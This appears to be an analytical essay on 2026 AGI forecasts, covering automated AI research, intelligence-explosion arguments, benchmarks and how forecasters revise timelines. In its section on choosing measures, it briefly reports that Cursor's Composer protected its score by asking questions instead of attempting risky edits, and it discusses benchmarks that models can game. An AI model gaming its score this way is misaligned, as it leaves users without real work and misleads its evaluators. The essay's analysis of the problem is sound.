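Patel cites mathematics as evidence that AI can solve hard problems with checkable answers. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem, without being able to do either.

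He also thinks the inability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures, while AI labs mostly want methods that work. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas and testing the results might have found it.

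The weakest step is the last one, that faster research will supply the missing abilities. By Patel's own account, the six years of progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026 made models far better at basically everything but didn't give him a video editor, so another leap of the same size might not either. He expects it to, because advances in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They first trained reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models became useful in many other fields. These examples are a good reason to expect new methods to spread too, but GPT-6 had the benefit of both advances and still didn't give him a video editor.

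The *AI 2027* team expects the same order of events. It calls the first system a Superhuman AI Researcher and the second, which could automate all white-collar work, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

### How much of its own development Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people supervising (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*).

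IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude already leads 26% of the company's internal AI R&D work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 types. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which ranges from people working without AI to AI working without people. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90%.

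The rise is steep, but a Claude model did the grading, and the figure doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks would add to that speedup. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its numbers, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

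METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measured the pace more directly by examining Anthropic for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times if the data include other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

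Patel's forecast requires much more than a doubling. To repeat the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year, labs would have to work about six times as fast as they did on average over those six years. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved (*Import AI 455*, 2026). Owen (2026) answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

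### Choosing something to measure

In November, Patel answered a post on X by Cindy Wu, who objected that a lab has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it. She thinks turning vague ideas into goals that a model can't game is "most of the game of making AGI". Cursor's Composer is a small-scale example of the problem. It learned to protect its score by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits.

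Patel replied that labs already have good measures, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves.

None of them measures how well a model learns a job. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The video game measure has been partly tested. GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September, usually in fewer moves than people, but in November Patel still had no AI video editor. Measurement may also be getting harder, as METR reports in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

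In Patel's September discussion, Millidge said people repeatedly expect AI to be amazing once it can win at chess or solve hard mathematics problems, but when it does, the impact is modest. If this pattern continued, AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark and still struggle with real work. He thought this was unlikely because he already saw skills from reinforcement learning carrying over to new tasks.

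A lab could meet part of Wu's objection by testing a learning method on tasks that weren't used to develop it. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis by the research organization Forethought, suggests developing the method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on World of Warcraft, specialized accounting software and old government computer systems. Such a varied test would be hard for an AI to game.

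### Learning without customers

Reed doubts that any set of tests inside a data center would be enough. The title of his essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. He thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence.

Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practice. He cites Mechanize, which describes each of its training environments as a week of one engineer's work to fix one weakness in a model. He also notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Grading is harder still for skills the AI doesn't understand yet. Reed asks, for example, how one Claude model could tell, from a test alone, whether its new algorithm had made the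 next model better at becoming president.

Simulation is also limited because some information doesn't exist until people act. Until customers see a new product, nobody knows exactly what they will pay for it. Reed compares an AI fresh from the data center to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he plans for weeks before each 12-hour game and the plan is worthless about five minutes in.

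Forethought answers that Reed's evidence concerns trained models, whereas an AI researcher would be designing a learning algorithm. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. The transformer was first used for text and also works for images and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it to do string theory.

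These examples show that a learning algorithm can work in a new field, but most don't show that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and transformers usually need very large image collections. Only human learning is clearly both general and efficient, and, as Reed points out, evolution could test it in the real world.

His argument applies best to a data center cut off from the economy, but the leading labs have customers and can pay companies for access to real work. Forethought assumes that AI developers could check their methods on some real tasks, so the disagreement is about how many real tasks they need and how quickly they can get them.

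### How much data would slow an explosion

Forethought divides future progress into three phases. In the second, a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems rapidly improve AI methods while computing power grows slowly.

| Phase | Main data problem | Forethought's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | There are few records of skills such as choosing an experiment | A significant delay is possible if reinforcement learning generalizes poorly |
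| Software intelligence explosion | Data from people becomes outdated, or no longer good enough | It would be surprising if this more than doubled the length of the phase |
| Spread through the economy | Labs have no data on how to do most jobs | AI would do most work in competitive industries within about a year |

The explosion starts roughly when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. Forethought expects these systems to need much more data than people to learn a new skill, but to make up for it by being more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable. In that case, automating AI research doesn't require human-level sample efficiency, which would instead be one of the results of the automated research.

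Two problems would slow the explosion. The first is what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Labs now improve their training data by collecting examples from skilled people. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples than any person could supply. It can do this by thinking for longer, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but this is more work than copying an expert.

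The other problem, the "paradigm tax", is that an AI might be worse at using its own inventions than at using human ones. Models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A technique that an AI invents has no such material, and a few write-ups won't teach it to a model that needs so many examples.

Forethought thinks that each step "might take 50% longer" as a result, but that progress would still accelerate because the slowdown stays about the same from step to step. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that, without the slowdown, each step would take half as long as the one before.

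| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the handicap | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| With every step 50% longer | 18 months | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |

Each step still takes half as long as the one before, and the whole sequence takes less than a year longer. The handicap would have to double at every step to cancel the acceleration in this example.

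The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the steps would have been getting shorter anyway. Forethought's 50% is also a judgment rather than a measurement. Forethought acknowledges that a shortage of computing power is a more serious threat. If some improvements to AI methods work only in ever larger training runs, progress might be half as fast without them, which could "very plausibly block" the explosion.

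*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth heading towards infinity by a fixed date, the most extreme outcome, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Each cycle of self-improvement would have to get shorter, with its length shrinking rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always took at least a month, for example, the steps in the table would stop shrinking at one month. Progress could still be extremely fast, so this limit does little to rule out superintelligence by 2030.

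A delay at an earlier step, automating AI research in the first place, would affect Patel's date most. He expects this step within about two years, but Forethought thinks a lack of data could delay it significantly.

### Faster engineering, similar models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Lambert thinks researchers at the labs expect too much from the huge acceleration they are seeing in engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at running work across large numbers of chips. He thinks it reasonable that AI could automate pretraining research for today's class of models in two to three years, but he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically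 different in nature".

Lambert calls the process "lossy self-improvement" and gives three reasons for it in an earlier essay, *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). First, the research that AI can automate is too narrow to offset the exponentially rising cost of better models. Second, each additional agent working in parallel contributes less than the one before. Third, building a model depends on scarce resources and on politics, where AI can't help much.

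Lambert accepts that designing and testing experiments could soon go ten times as fast, but he doesn't accept the same for coming up with hypotheses or building intuition. If these two parts of the job now take equal time, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even if designing and testing experiments took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

Patel's transformer example is a partial answer. If a better learner is another combination of existing ideas, a system that runs thousands of experiments could find it without much intuition. The 3SUM algorithm shows that AI can make such a connection when the goal is clear. If the better learner depends on a concept that nobody has thought of, Lambert's doubts are more reasonable, since tests of research judgment give mixed results. He says "foundational, imagination-based" breakthroughs would change his mind.

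### If AI needs a new paradigm

Even if no amount of work on today's methods will produce a system that learns as people do, and the field needs a new paradigm (a basic change in how AI learns), timelines could still be short because that paradigm might arrive soon. Labs have good reason to keep scaling up methods that work. If those methods stopped improving, the labs could turn their researchers, agents and chips to finding new ones, all at about the same time. They might then try approaches they now avoid, such as Sutton and Javed's. Forethought also expects companies to search for new approaches on a massive scale if current ones stall.

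Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the right kind of paradigm turns up at random once every 20 years on average. The chance of getting it in the four years to the end of 2030 would then be about 18%. If automated research made the search three times as fast, the chance would rise to about 45%.

However, nobody knows the real rate, and a new idea takes time to develop. The transformer paper came out in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Forethought's tax would also apply to a new paradigm, since there would be no textbooks about it. The argument is a good reply to the claim that needing a new paradigm puts AGI decades away, but it doesn't show that the paradigm is close.

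### Waiting for organizations to change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI affects the world. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

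For example, an AI system might already be able to close the import firm's accounts, but the firm would still have to give it access to the bank, decide who answers for its mistakes, persuade an auditor and find other work for the bookkeeper. A model that learned on the job would make some of these changes easier but not others. If most firms are in this position, new capabilities are weak signposts for transformative AI, and how companies use existing models is a better signpost.

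Anthropic's figure rose from below 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that an organization can change quickly if it wants to. But an AI lab is unusually willing to adopt AI. Forethought argues that competition would push other organizations to adopt AI too, because once one company in an industry has done so, its rivals can't hold out for long. This argument is more convincing for software companies than for hospitals or courts.

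Lambert's forecast is compatible with slow organizational change. He expects the cost of using AI to fall almost exponentially, which would be a "massive boon" for its spread through the economy even if models become superhuman only at mathematics and programming.

### Prerequisites and results

The views differ on what has to come before transformative AI, and on what automated research could then deliver.

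| View | What has to come first | What automated AI research would deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI that matches the best researchers on checkable problems | Learning on the job, then expert skill in every field |
| Forethought | AI systems that do as much research alone as people do | Human-level sample efficiency, then most jobs |
| Reed | Practice in the real economy | Better test scores, but few skills outside programming and AI research |
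| Lambert | For superintelligence, new foundational ideas; for large economic effects, none of the five abilities | Cheaper and better-engineered models of the present kind |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Change in how people and organizations work | More capable AI, but not necessarily superintelligence |

Patel and Forethought treat continual learning and human-level sample efficiency as results of automated research. Lasting memory is probably also a result, because it comes with learning on the job. The prerequisites for automated research are solving unfamiliar problems and making discoveries when the goal is clear, and the best models have already done both. Inventing a new theory becomes a prerequisite only if improving today's methods can't produce a good learner.

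Some researchers expect the opposite order, with useful AI employees arriving before research speeds up dramatically. In September, according to Lambert's summary, Schulman predicted an "okay" AI remote worker for general office jobs in about a year, and O'Neill expected one in one to two years. Both thought this would happen before AI made researchers ten times as productive. If they are right, the AI video editor Patel describes might arrive early.

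A forecaster who accepts Patel's order can't treat AI's poor learning on the job as a sign that superintelligence is far off, since the ability to learn on the job might appear only months before it. The alternative is to track the automation of AI research. But *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast where that automation is heading, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

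Estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion therefore vary, though less than the arguments might suggest. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, still puts that chance at about 20%.

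## When does partial progress count, and when is raising the bar fair?

AI may gain a missing ability one part at a time. Suppose the import firm tries an AI bookkeeper for six months, and the bookkeeper remembers every fact people tell it but doesn't improve with practice. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about how much closer that brings AGI.

### A switch, a quantity or a bundle

Some people think a system either can learn on the job or can't, with nothing in between. By that standard the AI bookkeeper has failed, and forecasts shouldn't change. An employer often has to think this way, because a firm needs its human bookkeeper until the system can handle the whole job. But a forecaster who ignores partial progress gets no warning before the system reaches that point.

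In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs set up with an AI manager. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, so the business was failing. But the manager had hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier, and usually ordered the day's food on time. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this kind of messy work.

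Someone who sees the ability as a quantity would say the bookkeeper has come part of the way, and would ask how far and how fast. Answering that requires a scale, and one scale can show a large advance where another shows none. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra muddles benchmarks but speeds up AGI forecast") compares two general indexes of AI performance. Epoch AI's index put Astra clearly first, with 169 points. The other, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave Astra 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

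On the third view, the ability has several parts, and a model can gain some before others. The bookkeeper can now remember but doesn't yet improve with practice, so the forecaster crosses off memory and asks how hard improvement will be. Averages can hide this kind of gap. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that when a model succeeds half the time on average across a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them on every attempt, a third on some attempts and a third never. More attempts help with the middle third but not the last.

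AGI itself may be a bundle of abilities. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (2026) quotes an expert named Walsh, who says that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole. That part also combines several abilities, since ARC Prize designed the benchmark's games to test exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals and planning.

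The bundle view fits the bookkeeper example best, because written notes can supply one part of the capability without improving the other. The other two views are still useful within it, because each part can improve gradually, while the firm's decision to rely on the system is still yes or no.

### "We also need X, Y, and Z"

People who doubt that AGI is near are often accused of moving the goalposts, meaning that they name a harder test when AI passes their old one. In December 2025 Patel accepted that the accusation is often fair, but he argued that moving the goalposts is sometimes justified. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it couldn't. In his view, researchers had solved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which people had once thought would be enough for AGI. Yet AI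 companies were nowhere near earning trillions of dollars. He concluded that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow.

This is a reasonable way to learn from a failed prediction. "A system that can reason will be able to do most office jobs" is false if a system can reason but can't do those jobs. Doctors would stop using a blood test for the same reason if healthy people kept testing positive.

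But Patel also predicted his next revision. He expected that by 2030 there would be significant progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and that he would still say AGI needed "X, Y, and Z". The obvious objection is that no result could prove such a skeptic wrong, because a skeptic can respond to any success by adding another requirement. A poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* made a similar complaint about Chollet in March 2026, predicting that he would respond to a pass on ARC-AGI-3 by releasing ARC-AGI-4. The poster feared that this pattern could continue for 25 years.

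The reply isn't quite fair to Patel, who would accept AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. But that is the outcome he is trying to forecast, so it can't also serve as a signpost for it.

His defense also assumes that economic effects follow quickly once AI has the necessary abilities. If organizations take many years to change, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, the lack of effects doesn't show that a test was bad. Patel dismisses this explanation as "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI worker as good as a person would be easier to bring in. It could read all of a firm's records in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already worked well.

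Revenue then grew much faster than Patel expected. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year, which is in the range Patel had forecast for 2030. Yet Wiblin had seen no progress on continual learning. Patel concluded that a test was too easy when passing it didn't have the expected effects. By the same reasoning, if revenue grew this much without continual learning, then its absence should be less of an obstacle than people thought, at least to earning money. Continual learning may still be essential for automating whole jobs.

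### What Chollet said, and when

In January 2025, a month after o3 passed ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that passing showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said it revealed little about how intelligent a system was or how close it was to human intelligence.

His remark could look like an excuse because he wrote it after the result, but later evidence supported him, since o3 solved only about 3% of ARC-AGI-2. Still, he concedes a step from none of an ability to some of it. That step may be the most important one for a forecast, because it shows that a method can produce the ability at all. AI companies are good at improving the results of a method that works, and later models did well on ARC-AGI-2 too.

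When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that Chollet had also said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize kept to both statements when Astra almost completed the games in September, so it had not changed its standard.

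However, the makers of almost any benchmark could correctly say that passing it won't prove AGI. ARC Prize would have helped forecasters more by saying beforehand how much sooner they should expect AGI if a system got a near-perfect score.

People can also stick to a bar for too long. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user called intenex argued that Astra was effectively AGI. Someone replied that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had been their benchmark all their life and that they were "not about to start moving goalposts now". That position is consistent, but models that could pass the test in 2025 still couldn't do most people's jobs.

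### A rule for moving the bar

A simple fact about probability helps to separate a fair revision from an evasion. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI some chance of arriving by 2032 and is about to see the result of a test. Her forecast now has to equal the average of the forecasts she would make after each result, weighted by how likely the results are:

forecast now = (chance of a pass × forecast after a pass) + (chance of a failure × forecast after a failure)

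If a forecaster wouldn't shorten her timeline when AI gained an ability, then the lack of that ability was never a reason for a long one. Someone who cited AI's failure at unfamiliar games as evidence that AGI was far away can't dismiss a score of 100% on those games as irrelevant.

When a system passes a test, the forecaster should first change her forecast by as much as passing the old test warrants. She can then fairly raise the bar if she has evidence, besides the pass itself, that the test missed something. She should describe the new bar before any system has attempted it, and it should be one that people can meet, since AGI is supposed to match people.

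Patel had good evidence for his December revision, because models that passed the old tests couldn't do the jobs. One of his requirements, an AI that learns to edit videos for his channel, is specific, and an ordinary employee could meet it. Requiring "X, Y, and Z" would be fair only if he named them before AI could do them.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, is a harder case. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. A bet is a good way to fix a standard in advance, but if almost no human could meet a requirement, it's an unfair test of AGI however early he set it.

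Marcus's response to Astra, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was more measured. He called the model impressive and said the main question was how robust its new abilities were. He suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Astra's users can check that prediction, though he didn't say how many problems would prove him right.

The consulting firm Forrester also describes the opposite mistake. On September 6, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI, so nobody can tell whether he lowered the bar.

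Wiblin's new bar is a better model. He said in July that if the businesses run by AI managers became profitable and competed successfully with human managers, he would take it as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs. The condition is observable, human managers routinely meet it, and the AI managers were still losing money when he set it.

### One trial, two forecasts

The following probabilities are invented. Ruth and Omar both give AGI a 41% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Ruth thinks learning on the job is the last missing capability, so she gives it the same 41% chance of arriving by then. Omar thinks it is one of four missing capabilities, and gives each an independent 80% chance of arriving by then (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

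They both watch a trial of the AI bookkeeper, and they agree about what the possible results would mean.

| Result of the trial | Chance if AI will learn on the job by 2032 | Chance if it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers facts and improves with practice | 30% | 5% |
| Only remembers facts | 50% | 35% |
| Does neither | 20% | 60% |

Suppose the bookkeeper does both. Ruth's new forecast comes from Bayes' rule, which weighs how well each possibility predicted the result:

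(0.41 × 0.30) / (0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.05) = 81%

The same rule raises Omar's chance for this one ability from 80% to 96%. But three other obstacles remain, each at 80%, so his forecast for AGI is only 0.96 × 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

| | Ruth: the last obstacle | Omar: one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 41% | 41% |
| Remembers and improves | 81% | 49% |
| Only remembers | 50% | 44% |
| Does neither | 19% | 29% |

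The same success shifts Ruth's estimate by 40 percentage points and Omar's by 8. Partial progress shifts both estimates a little, because a system that remembers facts is somewhat more likely to appear if full learning is on its way.

Omar's small change to his forecast is fair, provided he listed his other obstacles before the trial. But if AI later passes equally good tests of the other three abilities, he should raise it to 59%, then 71%, then 85%.

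Now suppose he responds to the first success by adding a fifth obstacle, again with an 80% chance. His forecast becomes 0.96 × 0.8⁴ = 39%, which is lower than before the trial. This could be right if the trial exposed a problem nobody had thought of. But if he does the same after every success, his timeline will get longer each time AI improves.

### How forecasts moved after tests fell

Real forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved later during 2025, while AI was passing tests. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists dated forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds forecasts from Metaculus and the two researchers' forecasts for an Automated Coder, a system that an AI company would rather keep than its human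 software engineers.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AGI | 2060 (in 2021) | 2050 (July 2022) |
| Lifland, AGI | 2035 (mid-2024) | 2032 (December 2024) |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 (January 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) |
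| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 (around January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |

In his first and simplest revision, Lifland brought his date forward by ten years because models had improved much faster than he expected on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

In 2025 the new reasoning models were much better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), people in the industry had hoped their training would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one plausible route to very rapid progress. In Omar's terms, people had expected overcoming one obstacle to raise the chances of overcoming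 the others, but the obstacles were more independent than they had hoped.

Faster progress can still make short timelines less likely if forecasters had thought even faster progress was plausible. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He relied partly on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024, but he had thought an even faster year was plausible.

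The forecasts shortened again in early 2026, but little of the change came from progress on the named missing abilities. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its change mainly to faster progress in programming. Wiblin was surprised by how useful AI agents had become with "literally no progress", as far as he could tell, on supposed obstacles such as continual learning. By July his timeline was about a year shorter, partly because of these agents, rising revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research.

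Kokotajlo also lowered a bar. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Other people would find it hard to check that reason. In its next update, AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder requires, and it added two methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, though the forecasters noted that they might have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

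Chollet's forecasts are the most relevant to missing abilities, because he designed the tests. In 2025, after o3 had passed ARC-AGI-1, he reportedly cut his estimate of the time until AGI from ten years to five. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he reportedly expected AGI in the early 2030s, which is about the same as his 2025 forecast.

He thought a leading model would need about a year to master ARC-AGI-3, and Astra took about six months. In a remark quoted in the replies to intenex, he wrote that this progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Pixel Magazine, relaying a report by The Decoder, says he also brought his AGI forecast forward, but it gives no new date. His quoted remark is about one benchmark, so it doesn't show how far his AGI forecast moved.

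When models master a test, forecasters also lose a way of telling that AGI is still far off. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, and METR had no standard tasks long enough to measure them properly. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, who wrote in a personal capacity in March that we "no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon".
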